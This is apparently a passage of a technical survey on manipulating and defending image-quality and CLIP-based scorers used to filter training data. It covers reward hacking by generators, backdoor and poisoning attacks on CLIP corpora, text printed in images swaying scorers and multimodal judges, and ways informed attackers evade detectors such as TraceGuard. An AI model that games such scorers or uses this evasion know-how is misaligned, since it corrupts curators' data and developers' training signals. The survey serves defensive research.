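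Yu, Tian and colleagues (*The Devil is in the Details*, 2023) ran into this problem in DataComp, a competition to select training data for CLIP-style models. To address it, they mirrored each image before calculating its CLIP score. OpenAI had trained CLIP without mirrored images, so the model reads reversed text poorly but still recognises a mirrored dog. One image captioned "Flow Seekers By Blue Derby Pods Ride" scored 0.478 normally and 0.144 when mirrored. The first score is well above LAION's threshold of 0.28, but the second is below the 0.19 that Yu and colleagues required of mirrored images.

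The mirrored score selected better training data when the filter kept 40% of the images or fewer. The correction depends on the version of CLIP, since a model trained on mirrored images might read reversed text. It also wouldn't stop an attacker, who could print the caption backwards so that mirroring makes it readable.

Other researchers had used text detectors to find and cover the writing before calculating the score. Yu and colleagues tried this too, but it didn't work well in their pipeline. They also warned against removing every image with text, because models need such images to learn to read. Adding 1.6 million images with digits raised their model's accuracy at recognising digits from 12% to 30%.

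More recent pipelines vary in how they treat text in images. Merchant and colleagues limit how much of an image text may cover, while the Intern Lumina U2 pipeline uses a multimodal judge instead of a CLIP score to check whether an image matches its prompt. This removes CLIP's particular weakness but may not solve the general problem, since instructions printed in an image can also sway such judges. HiDream.ai writes new captions only after computing a score based on the old ones, so the new captions can't correct that score.

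### Bias in the LAION predictor

The LAION aesthetic predictor scores some kinds of art much higher than others, even when nobody optimises for its score. Taylor and colleagues ran it on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the departments of Islamic, Egyptian, or Greek and Roman art, or from the department covering Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. The medium may explain part of the gap, because the predictor tends to score photographs of three-dimensional objects lower than flat pictures.

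A second collection, mostly of modern Western art, reduces that problem. Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits made up 39% of it but 73% of the images scoring 6.5 or more. The predictor gave such scores to 208 of 214 pictures by Édouard Cortès, a painter of Paris streets, but to only one of 762 by Pablo Picasso. In LAION's own data, images whose captions mentioned women were more likely than average to reach 6.5, while those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely.

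The training data may explain this. About 60% of the images came from an English-language photography contest site, 34% were AI-generated and 6% were logos. Most of the people who rated the generated images were AI enthusiasts, probably living mainly in the United States and Europe. The contest photographs averaged 210 ratings each, compared with 1.2 for the generated images and 1.5 for the logos. Many of the labels therefore record one person's opinion.

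The ratings also measured different things. Contest voters judged how well a photograph suited a theme, while the other raters said how much they liked an image. Photographs for themes such as fear tended to get lower ratings, so the predictor may have learned to score gloomy subjects lower.

These preferences also affect where training images come from. The 25 largest web domains supply about 52% of the images scoring 6.5 or more, compared with about 36% of those scoring 4.5 or more. Thirteen domains are in the top 25 at both thresholds. Most of the other 12 at the 6.5 threshold are smaller sites where artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt, Redbubble and 500px.

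Bias is different from inflation. The distinction is easier to see if the error has two parts:

score = true quality + bias for this kind of image + remaining error

A Cortès street scene may get a high score because of bias, but nobody has inflated that score. Inflation occurs when someone alters an image or a generator and the score rises more than people's ratings do. This comparison also depends on whose ratings count as true quality, since the contest photographers might prefer Cortès to Picasso.

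Bias can still inflate scores. A generator trained on a scorer that favours bright colours can get higher scores by making every picture brighter, including those that should be dark. Ratings from a wider range of people could reduce this bias but leave the scorer just as easy to fool with a faint perturbation, and a scorer that resists perturbations could still rate Picasso's paintings too low.

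### Generated images in later datasets

People post generated images online, where crawlers can collect them for the next training set. If a developer tuned the generator to the same scorer that filters the dataset, the generator's images should pass the filter unusually often. This is inferred from separate findings rather than measured in a real crawl. The LAION images date from early 2022 or before, so the audit can't show how common such images are in newer collections.

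The FLUX experiment suggests how large the effect could be. Before any optimisation, FLUX's pictures already had an average aesthetic score of 5.99, while only about 0.5% of LAION's English-captioned images scored 6 or more. Suppose that 1% of a new crawl consists of pictures like these, that half of them reach 6, and that the other images score as they did in 2022. The share of generated images after filtering at 6 would be

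0.01 · 0.5 / (0.01 · 0.5 + 0.99 · 0.005) ≈ 50%

The real share could be much lower, because the FLUX pictures came from simple prompts about animals and people also post plenty of unattractive generated images. Some generated pictures deserve their high scores, so a large share would not by itself prove inflation.

The greater risk is that the scorer's errors build up. A generator trained on oversaturated pictures would produce more of them, and with an aesthetic filter that scores strong colours highly, they would end up in the next dataset. Jang and colleagues' logo passed from one generator to the next in much the same way.

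## Making quality models harder to fool

Developers can make a quality model harder to fool by changing how they train or build it, by altering each image before scoring it, or by combining many noisy scores. All three are meant to make the score respond less to tiny, deliberate changes. But they can reduce accuracy, because the model has to respond to faint noise, blur and compression faults.

### Reducing the model's sensitivity

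The gradient penalty that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024 shrinks the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which sets an attacker's first-order gain. Calculating the penalty exactly would mean differentiating the gradient itself, which is slow for large networks. They estimated it from one small step in the attacker's best direction:

loss = prediction error + λ · ((S(x + h · sign(g)) − S(x)) / h)²

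Here h is the step size and λ is the penalty weight. The researchers trained four models on CLIVE with and without the penalty, then attacked each version. The table shows the typical score change on a 100-point scale under FGSM and under Korhonen and You's transfer attack.

| Model | Rank correlation, unaltered images: normal / penalty | FGSM: normal / penalty | Transfer attack: normal / penalty |
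|---|---|---|---|
| HyperIQA | 0.90 / 0.86 | 19.2 / 7.9 | 13.7 / 10.1 |
| DBCNN | 0.87 / 0.86 | 32.8 / 19.1 | 6.5 / 5.3 |
| Linearity | 0.83 / 0.82 | 48.1 / 37.0 | 14.8 / 12.4 |
| MANIQA | 0.88 / 0.87 | 15.5 / 6.6 | 7.8 / 6.7 |

The penalty's benefit varied widely. It raised the correlation between HyperIQA's scores before and after FGSM from 0.04 to 0.94, preserving almost the whole ranking, but the correlation for Linearity stayed at −0.43. FGSM is also a favourable test, because the penalty is based on the same kind of step. The penalty reduced the transfer attack's effect by only 14% to 26%.

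A stronger penalty protects better but reduces accuracy more. The step size, h, also affects both. With h = 0.001 instead of 0.01, FGSM moved DBCNN's scores by only 7.4 points, but the model's rank correlation on unaltered images fell to 0.79.

Zhang's attack moved MANIQA's scores by less than 0.1 points even without the penalty, but this result makes MANIQA look more robust than it is. MANIQA's scores were among those that shifted most under repeated attack steps in the AAAI benchmark, so Zhang's attack probably worked badly with these settings, which were the same for every model.

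*Robustness as Architecture* changes the network instead of the training objective. An ordinary layer can stretch a small difference between two inputs into a larger one, whereas an orthogonal layer H preserves its length:

‖H(x + d) − H(x)‖ = ‖d‖

The developers insert a block with such a layer near the end of the network, prune 10% of the weights and retrain for five epochs. The block can't undo stretching in earlier layers, but placing it at the start disrupted what the network had already learned, and Linearity's rank correlation on unaltered images fell from 0.93 to 0.77.

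The developers compared their design with the gradient penalty and with adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images. The "gain" columns combine results from an eight-step attack at budgets from 2/255 to 10/255, so the figures are meaningful only relative to one another.

| Defence | Linearity: correlation | Linearity: gain | KonCept: correlation | KonCept: gain | TReS: correlation | TReS: gain |
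|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.926 | 1.821 | 0.915 | 1.190 | 0.918 | 1.086 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.904 | 1.479 | 0.794 | 0.250 | 0.887 | 0.748 |
| Adversarial training | 0.855 | 1.373 | 0.815 | 0.078 | 0.886 | 1.085 |
| Orthogonal block | 0.921 | 1.481 | 0.884 | 0.534 | 0.919 | 1.084 |

The orthogonal block preserved accuracy best. The loss was under 1% on Linearity and TReS, as its developers reported, but about 3% on KonCept. Adversarial training almost eliminated the attack's score gain on KonCept but lowered rank correlation by 0.1. Neither defence protected TReS against this attack, so a defence that works on one model may not work on another.

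The block also slows the model down. Before pruning, it nearly tripled the time Linearity needed to score the test set, from 32 to 90 seconds.

### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the current version of the model at every step, then adjusts the model to score the attacked images correctly:

minimise the average of max error(S(x + d), y), over all changes d within the budget

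Labeling an attacked training image is easy for a classifier, because a dog with faint noise on it is still a dog. But if people rated a photograph 70, the attacked version might deserve 69 or 60. Collecting new ratings is impractical because training keeps producing new attacked images, and keeping the original 70 could train the model to ignore noise.

In their benchmark of defences, Gushchin et al. lowered the quality labels of attacked training images according to how much SSIM or LPIPS had changed. SSIM worked better, and the most robust models came from training with a perturbation budget of only 2/255. However, the developer has to recalibrate the reduction for each dataset because rating scales differ, and an attack can also fool the metric that sets the reduction.

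Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026), in *BiRQA*, avoid setting an exact label. Each training batch contains 16 images, of which they attack eight and leave eight unaltered as anchors. The score of an attacked image should stay between those of the two anchors whose ratings are closest to its own, one above and one below. The penalty is proportional to

max(0, S(attacked) − S(upper anchor), S(lower anchor) − S(attacked))

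On a 100-point scale, a batch covers a band of only 5 points and its anchors are about 0.7 points apart, so the method would train the model to score an attacked image almost as highly as before even if the attack visibly damaged it. Gushchin and colleagues assume that perturbations are invisible or only slightly visible.

They also prove a limit on the error. If the anchors' scores are accurate to within a, the neighbouring anchors' ratings are within c of the image's own, and no score oversteps its anchor by more than v, then

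largest error ≤ a + c + v

In the example on a ten-point scale, the limit is 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.45 points. It depends on conditions checked within a training batch, so it may not hold for a new image or a stronger attack.

BiRQA is a full-reference metric, meaning it compares an image with its original, so it can't score most web pictures. In the main test with human choices, a metric is given an original and two damaged versions, and its accuracy is how often it picks the version that people considered closer to the original. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. AutoAttack combines several strong attacks, and Square Attack is a query attack. The attack budget was 8/255.

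| Training | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.794 | 0.376 | 0.571 |
| Attacked images, original labels | 0.771 | 0.417 | 0.614 |
| Attacked images, adjusted labels | 0.771 | 0.485 | 0.662 |
| Attacked images, anchors | 0.782 | 0.580 | 0.690 |

The treatment of labels affects how well a model is protected. Anchors gave the best protection and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only 0.012. But accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.580, only slightly better than guessing. Training LPIPS in the same way raised its accuracy from 0.135 to 0.459, which is still worse than guessing.

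The test was fairly demanding, since AutoAttack had white-box access and the researchers had trained against a different, ten-step attack. But both attacks make small changes to pixel values, and both had a budget of 8/255. On a second dataset, the researchers tried budgets from 2/255 to 10/255. Training took 259 minutes instead of 105, but scoring takes no longer.

### Altering the image before scoring

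Purification alters an image before the model scores it, to try to disrupt any adversarial perturbation. It works with an existing scorer without retraining. Losing some detail may not matter for a classifier, but that detail is often what a quality model has to score. If a denoiser removes camera noise along with the perturbation, the model scores a cleaner picture than the one uploaded, so the defence itself inflates the score. Blurring can also hide compression faults and make a sharp photograph look soft.

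Gushchin and colleagues tried three kinds of purification with the normally trained BiRQA. One of them, DiffPure, adds noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise.

| Step before scoring | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.794 | 0.376 | 0.571 |
| Random flip | 0.751 | 0.422 | 0.606 |
| Random rotation | 0.720 | 0.390 | 0.541 |
| DiffPure | 0.741 | 0.452 | 0.712 |

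All three reduced accuracy on unaltered images more than training with anchors did, and none raised the metric to 0.50 under AutoAttack. Rotation even made Square Attack more effective. DiffPure did best against that attack, slightly ahead of training with anchors.

How well purification works depends on whether the attacker plans for it. Gushchin et al. ran 14 attacks on seven no-reference models, first ignoring the defence and then, where possible, computing gradients through it. The last column gives the average score change as a percentage of the model's range.

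| Step before scoring | Correlation: unaltered | Correlation: attacker ignores defence | Correlation: attacker targets defence | Score change: attacker targets defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.748 | 0.453 | – | – |
| Flip | 0.768 | 0.710 | 0.356 | 88% |
| Differentiable JPEG | 0.729 | 0.703 | 0.651 | 32% |
| Rotation | 0.667 | 0.582 | 0.502 | 19% |
| DiffPure | 0.566 | 0.549 | 0.466 | 28% |
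| Gaussian blur | 0.569 | 0.347 | 0.278 | 49% |

Flipping the image was an excellent defence only against attackers who didn't allow for it. An attacker who knows the image will always be flipped can compute the perturbation for the mirrored picture. Keeping the flip secret would help against perturbations computed on a public model, but not against a query attack, because the returned scores already include the effect of the flip.

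The differentiable form of JPEG compression preserved the ranking best, but scores still moved by about a third of the range, which would push many poor images over a fixed threshold. Rotation limited the score changes better, but the ranking of unaltered images was less accurate. With DiffPure, that ranking was even less accurate, and processing took 2.6 seconds per image.

Compression has done badly as a defence in tests on image classifiers. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, attacked several compression defences with methods designed to defeat them. At an attack budget of 4/255, one classifier had 5% accuracy with JPEG and 39% with a learned compressor that produces realistic pictures, though the latter figure fell to 6% at 16/255.

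Räber and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to the detail these compressors invent. Such a compressor may replace the texture of a tree's leaves with plausible new leaves, which makes the result harder for an attacker to control. This is harmless when the task is to recognise a tree, but it could be a serious problem for a quality model, because the invented leaves might be sharper than the real ones.

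### Certified smoothing

The defences so far have no guarantee against an attack that nobody has tried. Certified smoothing does offer one. In image space, the defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture, scores them all and uses the median. If σ is the strength of the noise, then for every change d whose length ‖d‖ is at most r,

L ≤ median score of x + d ≤ U

L and U are the percentiles of the original picture's noisy scores at Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. When r is half of σ, these are roughly the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the median is 5.2 and the 69th percentile is 5.4, no change of length r or less can raise the smoothed score above 5.4. The defender has to estimate the percentiles from a limited number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

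The guarantee holds only for very small changes to an image. Gushchin et al. divided scores into bands and used smoothing to guarantee that an image would stay in its band if the change to its pixels had a length r of no more than about 0.2. Changing each of an image's 589,824 pixel values by 8/255 gives a length of √589,824 × 8/255, or about 24. Assuming the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1, the guarantee covered less than a hundredth of that length. Two other methods, which smooth the score itself, limited its movement to about 1.3% of the range, again only for changes within a small fixed distance. The researchers tested the certified methods on only ten images per attack.

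Noise also damages the detail that the model is supposed to assess, so *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) puts a small denoising network between the noise and the scorer and trains it as part of the scoring system.

Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2025), in *FS-IQA*, leave the picture alone and add noise to its features instead:

1. Run the main network once and reduce its output to 512 numbers between 0 and 1.
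2. Add random noise to those numbers 2,000 times, and score each version with a small final network.
3. Take the median as the score, and calculate L and U from the percentiles.
4. Work out how large a change to the picture the guarantee covers.

The last step uses the Jacobian J, which describes how the features respond to small changes in the pixels. Its norm ‖J‖ is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a change, so

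r = σ / ‖J‖

If σ is 0.5 and the network can amplify a change 50-fold, r is 0.01. Because the formula is a first-order approximation, the features could respond more strongly than J predicts even within r, so the guarantee is less strict than that of image-space smoothing.

The table compares the methods on KonIQ-10k, with results averaged over DBCNN, HyperIQA and KonCept. The middle columns show the rank correlation with people's ratings at three noise strengths.

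| Method | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | Time with guarantee | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain median smoothing | 0.66 | 0.38 | −0.04 | 4.2 s | 3.8 s |
| *Stochastic BIQA* | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.9 s | 7.4 s |
| FS-IQA | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 6.9 s | 0.033 s |

FS-IQA loses very little accuracy compared with the best undefended model in the KonIQ study, which reached 0.92. However, comparing it with pixel-noise methods at the same noise level overstates its advantage, because noise of 0.5 on the features isn't equivalent to noise of 0.5 on the pixels. A fair comparison would measure each method's accuracy when all are set to protect against the same change in the image.

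FS-IQA also gave no guarantee for 1.5% of images. The running time is a bigger obstacle for dataset filters. Certifying LAION's 2.37 billion images with English captions would take one graphics card about 520 years. Scoring them without certificates would take about 2.5 years, which is feasible with many cards.

Shumitskaya and colleagues also tested FS-IQA far beyond its certified range, where it has no guarantee, by attacking 100 images with repeated gradient steps. The undefended KonCept's scores rose by up to 60%, while the defended version's scores fell, as they should for visibly damaged pictures. But the researchers appear to have computed the image changes using the undefended KonCept. If so, the test doesn't show how well FS-IQA would withstand an attack aimed at it directly.

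### Robust CLIP encoders

Aesthetic predictors and CLIP scores depend on the same image encoder, so a more robust encoder could protect both. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, retrained CLIP's encoder with a method called FARE. It looks for the worst change d within a budget of 4/255 and trains the new encoder f to minimise

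‖f(x + d) − f_original(x)‖²

The attacked image should get the same embedding that the original CLIP gave the unaltered image. This needs no ratings or captions, and the new embeddings remain compatible with CLIP's text encoder.

For a linear aesthetic predictor with weights w, the benefit is easy to express:

change in score ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖change in embedding‖

If the encoder halves the greatest possible change in the embedding, it also halves this limit on score inflation.

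Croce and colleagues tested the encoders on judging which of two pictures looked more like a third. On the NIGHTS dataset, retraining raised one CLIP model's agreement with people from 87.2% to 90.6% on unaltered images, and from 0% to 74.3% under attack. The improvement on unaltered images may have occurred because the encoder came to rely less on patterns that people can't see. On ordinary classification tasks, however, retraining lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

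The most relevant test for dataset filters targeted LAION's detector for unsafe images, which, like the aesthetic predictor, is a small network on top of CLIP embeddings. The researchers attacked CLIP with a budget of 8/255, without using knowledge of the small network. The share of unsafe images the detector caught fell from 99.6% to 28.2%, and an attack with full access reduced it to zero.

A detector that used the robust encoder to compare pictures with a small labelled collection still caught 82.8%. Rejecting any picture that either detector flagged raised this to at least 91.0% under the same attack. However, the combined filter also rejected 10.4% of safe pictures, compared with 1.8% for LAION's detector alone. A quality filter choosing from billions of pictures could probably tolerate such losses. Croce and colleagues leave the use of their encoders for image quality and caption matching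 to future work, so the benefit for those scores is still a prediction.

### Visible edits, backdoors and reward hacking

Training a model against small pixel changes does not prepare it for a contrast filter or a caption printed across the picture. White lettering that covers 2,000 black pixels makes a change of length √(2,000 × 3), or about 77, which is nearly 400 times the typical certified length of 0.2. Gushchin et al. tested attacks that recolour a picture, warp it or add a patch, and concluded that no defence worked in every scenario. A filter designed against the recolouring attack had the worst rank correlation of all, 0.177, when attackers targeted the defences. None of these studies tested multimodal judges, which printed captions can sway.

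Adversarial training might also weaken a backdoor's faint trigger, but these studies didn't test this. Pruning 40% of the network failed to remove the BAIQA backdoor, so the 10% pruning in *Robustness as Architecture* is unlikely to help.

Croce and colleagues started from a noisy grey image and adjusted its pixels to match a caption as closely as possible. The result was mostly noise with the normal CLIP, but recognisable subjects appeared with the robust versions. This suggests that training a generator on a robust scorer may make reward hacking harder, because meaningless patterns would be less likely to earn a high score.

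Making a quality score less sensitive to individual pixels wouldn't remove the incentive to produce images with visible faults that can raise the score, such as oversaturated colours and duplicated limbs, because these faults don't depend on faint perturbations. Developers would need to correct which features the scorer rewards, for example by adding ratings of faulty pictures or a separate check for faults, as ArtifactReward does.

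## Detecting manipulated scores in a pipeline

Even a hardened scorer will overrate some manipulated images. Pipeline operators can look for these images after scoring, either by testing each one or by searching the whole collection for suspicious patterns. They can also run the pipeline in ways that give manipulators fewer opportunities.

### Scoring an image twice

A mirrored photograph looks about as good as the original, so a quality model should give both nearly the same score. An adversarial perturbation depends on the exact arrangement of pixels and often loses much of its effect after a flip, a resize or recompression. The signal is therefore the change

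change = S(x) − S(T(x))

where S is the scorer and T is the transformation. The pipeline flags an image if the change is much larger than usual for ordinary images.

The benchmark of defences by Gushchin et al. provides indirect evidence for this check. Attacks on seven no-reference models moved scores by an average of 60% of the model's range. After the researchers flipped the attacked images, the scores were on average within 10% of the range of their original values, so the flip must have changed the attacked images' scores by an average of at least 50% of the range. The same calculation gives at least 50% for JPEG compression and 46% for resizing. But the researchers measured how well each step restores a score, so their figures don't show how often a detector would flag unmanipulated images.

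Small gains can go undetected. Suppose a flip typically changes the scores of ordinary images by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and the pipeline flags changes of more than 0.6. Image D in the first section's invented table needed only 0.3 extra points to pass the fixed threshold, so it would probably not be flagged. It needed more than 2.1 extra points to reach the top of the sorted list, and a gain that large would probably be flagged.

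The right check also depends on how someone altered the image. In *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics*, Gushchin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2024) tested 16 transformations and restoration methods against ten attacks. They had to train a separate network for an attack that recolours the whole picture, because methods that remove noise do little against it. Captions printed in the image are easier to expose, because mirroring them can make the image's CLIP score drop sharply. Multimodal judges are harder to check because some, such as Gemini, are inconsistent even on unaltered images.

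The idea of scoring twice comes from work on image classifiers. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) compared a classifier's predictions before and after simplifying the image, for example by reducing the number of colours, and flagged images whose predictions changed by more than a set threshold. In a test where half of the images were adversarial, the method was right about 99.74% of them. Later that year, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) showed that an attacker who knew the transformations could fool the classifier both before and after them while keeping the change below the threshold.

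An attacker who knows which transformation the pipeline uses can probably plan for it. In the benchmark by Gushchin et al., attackers who planned for a resize still moved scores by 81% of the range, almost as much as those who planned for a flip. Cropping, which involves random choices as rotation does, limited the change to 22%. Choosing the transformation at random for each image should therefore make evasion harder. Rotation makes scores less accurate, but this matters less here because the pipeline keeps the original score and uses the rotated image's score only for comparison. The alarm threshold would still need to be higher, since rotation also changes the scores of unmanipulated images.

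### Comparing different scorers

A pipeline can also flag images that one scorer rates far higher than another does. Suppose two scorers have a correlation of 0.8 on ordinary images, and each has a standard deviation of 1 after rescaling. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of

√(2 · (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 0.63

Suppose the pipeline flags an image when one scorer's score exceeds a second scorer's by more than three times the standard deviation of the differences between them. If those differences follow a bell curve, the pipeline will flag about one unmanipulated image in 740. But a manipulator who fools only the first scorer can still raise a typical image's score by about 1.9 standard deviations of that scorer's scores without being flagged, enough to move the image from the middle of that scorer's ranking to the top 3%.

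With a correlation of 0.95, the allowance would be half as large. But scorers that agree this closely have often been trained on similar data, so one perturbation is more likely to work on both. Transfer attacks computed on several models at once would weaken the check further.

Some evidence for comparing scorers comes from reward hacking. In *GDRO* (2026), a generator earned a reward for text that software could read. It learned to draw such dominant text that the reward reached its maximum while the rest of the picture lost detail. The score from a second model, UnifiedReward, tended to fall as this happened, so the developers used it to correct the reward:

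corrected reward = r · (u − 3) + 0.2

Here r is the original reward and u is UnifiedReward's score, which was mostly between 3 and 4. An image with the maximum text reward of 1 gets 1.0 if u is 3.8, but 0.4 if u is 3.2. The developers caution that UnifiedReward reflects the trend in reward hacking but doesn't measure it precisely.

Hong and colleagues found that UnifiedReward often gave the same score to a clean image and one with obvious structural faults. Other scorers also missed such faults, so agreement between scorers is weak evidence that an image is sound.

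Testing directly for a known fault avoids this problem, at least for that fault. Ban and colleagues could look for garbled text in a single image, but they had to compare the trained generator's image with the original generator's image for the same prompt to detect style drift. A curator has no such reference for a web image, so the comparison mainly helps developers who train generators.

### Detectors for recommender photos

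Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, describe an early detector for manipulated product photos, first released in 2023. It compares each photo with a cleaned copy:

1. A denoising network T produces the cleaned copy, T(x).
2. A second network f turns the photo and the copy into feature vectors.
3. The system flags the photo if ‖f(x) − f(T(x))‖ is greater than 0.2.

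During training, the second network learns to place clean photos and denoised copies close together and attacked photos far from them. The distance should therefore respond more to adversarial noise than to the ordinary detail that denoising removes.

The researchers tested the detector on 1,000 attacked and 1,000 clean photos, with perturbation budgets from 8/255 to 64/255. It correctly classified 95% to 97% of photos in Amazon's fashion category and 88% to 97% in the men's category. It did worst on the faintest perturbations. These attacks aimed to disrupt recommendations in general, whereas a seller would want to promote one product. An attacker who had both networks could also try to keep the distance below 0.2.

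A detector tested on equal numbers of attacked and clean photos looks more useful than it would be in a shop. If one photo in 1,000 were manipulated and the detector misclassified 5% of manipulated photos and 5% of clean ones, it would raise about 53 false alarms for every manipulated photo it caught.

No newer detector appears to be designed specifically for product photos. *GuardAgent* (2026), released in November, detects attempts to promote products in recommenders built on language models, but its tests use manipulated text.

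Another study from that month shows the limits of looking for unusual listings. In *C3H*, Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026) edited the text and images of nine items using only ordinary trimming, cropping and lighting changes. The items had not been in any test user's top 20, but after the edits they reached it for about 27% of users. Three anomaly filters left that share almost unchanged, even though each was set to reject 5% to 10% of ordinary items.

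### Searching a whole corpus for poison

Some manipulation is visible only across many images. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* relies on poisoned examples being rare. The developer first trains a CLIP model on the untrusted data, then draws random batches and measures how far each example is from its neighbours in the model's embedding space. If 0.01% of the data is poisoned, a poisoned example has about a 90% chance of being the only poisoned one in a batch of 1,024, in which case its neighbours are clean and relatively far away.

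One version of the method divides an example's distance to its 16th nearest neighbour by each neighbour's distance to its own 16th nearest neighbour, then averages the ratios to get a score. If the example's distance is 0.9 and its neighbours' distances are all 0.45, the score is 2, which suggests the example is an outlier.

With one kind of image encoder, this detection method ranked a poisoned example above a clean one at least 97% of the time for every attack tested. With another encoder, the lowest rate for any attack was 71%. Training the model took about 100 GPU-hours, and checking Conceptual Captions then took 15 minutes on four graphics cards.

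The search also found a backdoor that apparently nobody had planted. Similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, appeared 798 times in Conceptual Captions. The researchers reconstructed the trigger from two models trained on this kind of data and added it to test images. The trigger produced the associated label 92% of the time in one model and 99% in the other.

*TraceGuard*, released in September 2026, uses existing CLIP encoders, so the developer doesn't have to train a model on suspect data. Its premise is that a small set of poisoned examples must reinforce one another to change a model, and that this leaves traces in the corpus. It measures six features to detect these traces.

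Neighbour support measures how well a caption fits the captions of similar images:

support = average similarity between the caption and those of the 10 most similar images

Suppose an attacker inserts a phrase about bananas into the caption of a harbour photo. Captions of similar photos mention boats and water, so the phrase lowers the photo's support. The second feature, text-span frequency, measures the share of the corpus that contains each short phrase in the caption and keeps the largest. The banana phrase has a high frequency if the attacker has used it in many captions, but so do innocent stock phrases.

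Because either feature alone can be misleading, TraceGuard combines the six features into five rankings. It counts how many of these place an example among the most suspicious 10%. It then chooses one of the rankings and decides how much to remove from the top by maximising

p · (c − 2)

where p is the share removed and c is the difference between the average count above the cut and the average below it. In an invented corpus, c might be 3.5 for a cut at 1%, 2.8 at 5% and 2.2 at 10%. The formula gives 0.015, 0.040 and 0.020, so TraceGuard would start with a cut at 5%. It can then revise the selection, for instance by adding examples further down that share a rare phrase with the suspects.

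The developers tested 19 attack configurations:

| Method | Poisoned examples removed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| VDC | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| CLIP-score filter | 36.5% | 4.6% |
| Detect-CLIP | 7.4% | 3.8% |

The CLIP-score filter removed 97% of the poison in a simple patch attack but none in two subtler attacks, so a quality filter can't also serve as a general poison detector.

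Detect-CLIP appears to be the 2025 method, and it did surprisingly poorly here. Against the patch attack, it removed 4.8% of the poisoned examples and 5.0% of the clean ones, no better than choosing at random. In its developers' tests, it ranked patch-poisoned examples above clean ones at least 95% of the time. Against BadCLIP++, it caught 6% of the poisoned examples in TraceGuard's test, while the BadCLIP++ paper reports 68% for the same kind of detector. Its performance evidently depends heavily on the encoder and other settings, so TraceGuard's advantage is probably smaller than the table shows.

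### Where TraceGuard fails

Removing most of the poisoned examples doesn't always stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisoned examples in ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack's success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test, removing all the poisoned examples reduced the success rate to 1.6%.

An attacker who knows the method can sometimes evade it. In a backdoor attack on image retrieval, using two alternative wordings cut the share of poison removed from 100% to 13% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. Evasion was less useful with BadCLIP++, because changing both images and text let 99% of the poison through but cut the attack's success rate without any filter from 87% to 8%.

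TraceGuard also removed 5% to 10% of the examples in clean datasets from a single source and 20% of those in a clean mixture. Within the mixture, it removed 41% of the examples from Conceptual Captions but only 6% to 7% of those from COCO, another dataset of captioned photographs. A curator who ran it on every new collection could therefore change the balance between sources.

TraceGuard can also miss small amounts of poison. When the developers varied the share of BadCLIP++ poison, it caught none at the four rates they tried between 0% and 5%. But in the main test it caught all the BadCLIP++ poison at a rate of about 0.3%, so the surrounding clean data must matter as well. Performance also depends on the encoder. TraceGuard removed 100% of the BadCLIP++ poison with its default encoder but only 1% with another version of CLIP.

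All 19 attacks were attempts to poison a model. A picture with an accurate caption and an inflated aesthetic score would probably not show up in TraceGuard's features. A curator could look for such pictures in other ways, though the following ideas come from reasoning, not experiments.

If a vendor adds the same universal perturbation to every image, averaging the fine detail of 10,000 images would shrink unrelated detail about 100-fold but preserve the shared pattern. The vendor could defeat this check by cropping or resizing each image differently. The curator could also look for a gap in a vendor's scores just below the cut-off, because in an ordinary collection, scores just below a high cut-off are more common than scores just above it. But an honest vendor who removes weak images before submitting the rest would produce the same gap.

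### From error rates to a billion images

TraceGuard's average error rates would produce mostly false alarms in a web-scale collection. Suppose that 100,000 of a billion images are poisoned:

| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images | 98,400 | 1,600 |
| Clean images | 54 million | 946 million |

The share of removals that are correct is

98,400 / (98,400 + 54 million) ≈ 0.18%

or about one in 550. For half of the removals to be correct, TraceGuard would have to remove only about 0.01% of clean images instead of 5.4%. Checking all the removed images by hand, at ten seconds each, would take about 150,000 hours.

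The filter could still be worthwhile, because it would reduce the poisoned share about 60-fold, to 0.00017%. A curator with images to spare may accept the loss of 54 million clean ones, but shouldn't treat a removal as evidence against whoever supplied the image. The remaining poison could still do harm, since the share that Carlini and colleagues needed to attack CLIP, 0.00025%, isn't much higher.

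This calculation goes far beyond the experiments. TraceGuard's largest test corpus had about 592,000 examples, and its failures at low rates of BadCLIP++ poison suggest that it might catch much less than 98.4% of the poison at a rate of 0.01%. Extracting features and computing initial scores for that corpus took 79 to 107 minutes. At the same speed, a billion images would take three to four months, although a developer could divide the work among machines.

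### Controls on the process

A content hash is a short string computed from a file. If a curator publishes a hash for each linked image, developers can discard any file that has changed since the curator scored it. This check blocks the expired-domain attack, but it doesn't catch images manipulated before scoring, and it rejects images that a website has only recompressed.

Meyer, Padgett and colleagues (2024), in *Public Domain 12M*, stored all 12.4 million images in their dataset instead of relying on outside links, which they could do because the images were in the public domain or had an equivalent licence. They also waited two weeks before downloading new images from two sites with user uploads, which gave the sites' moderators time to remove bad ones.

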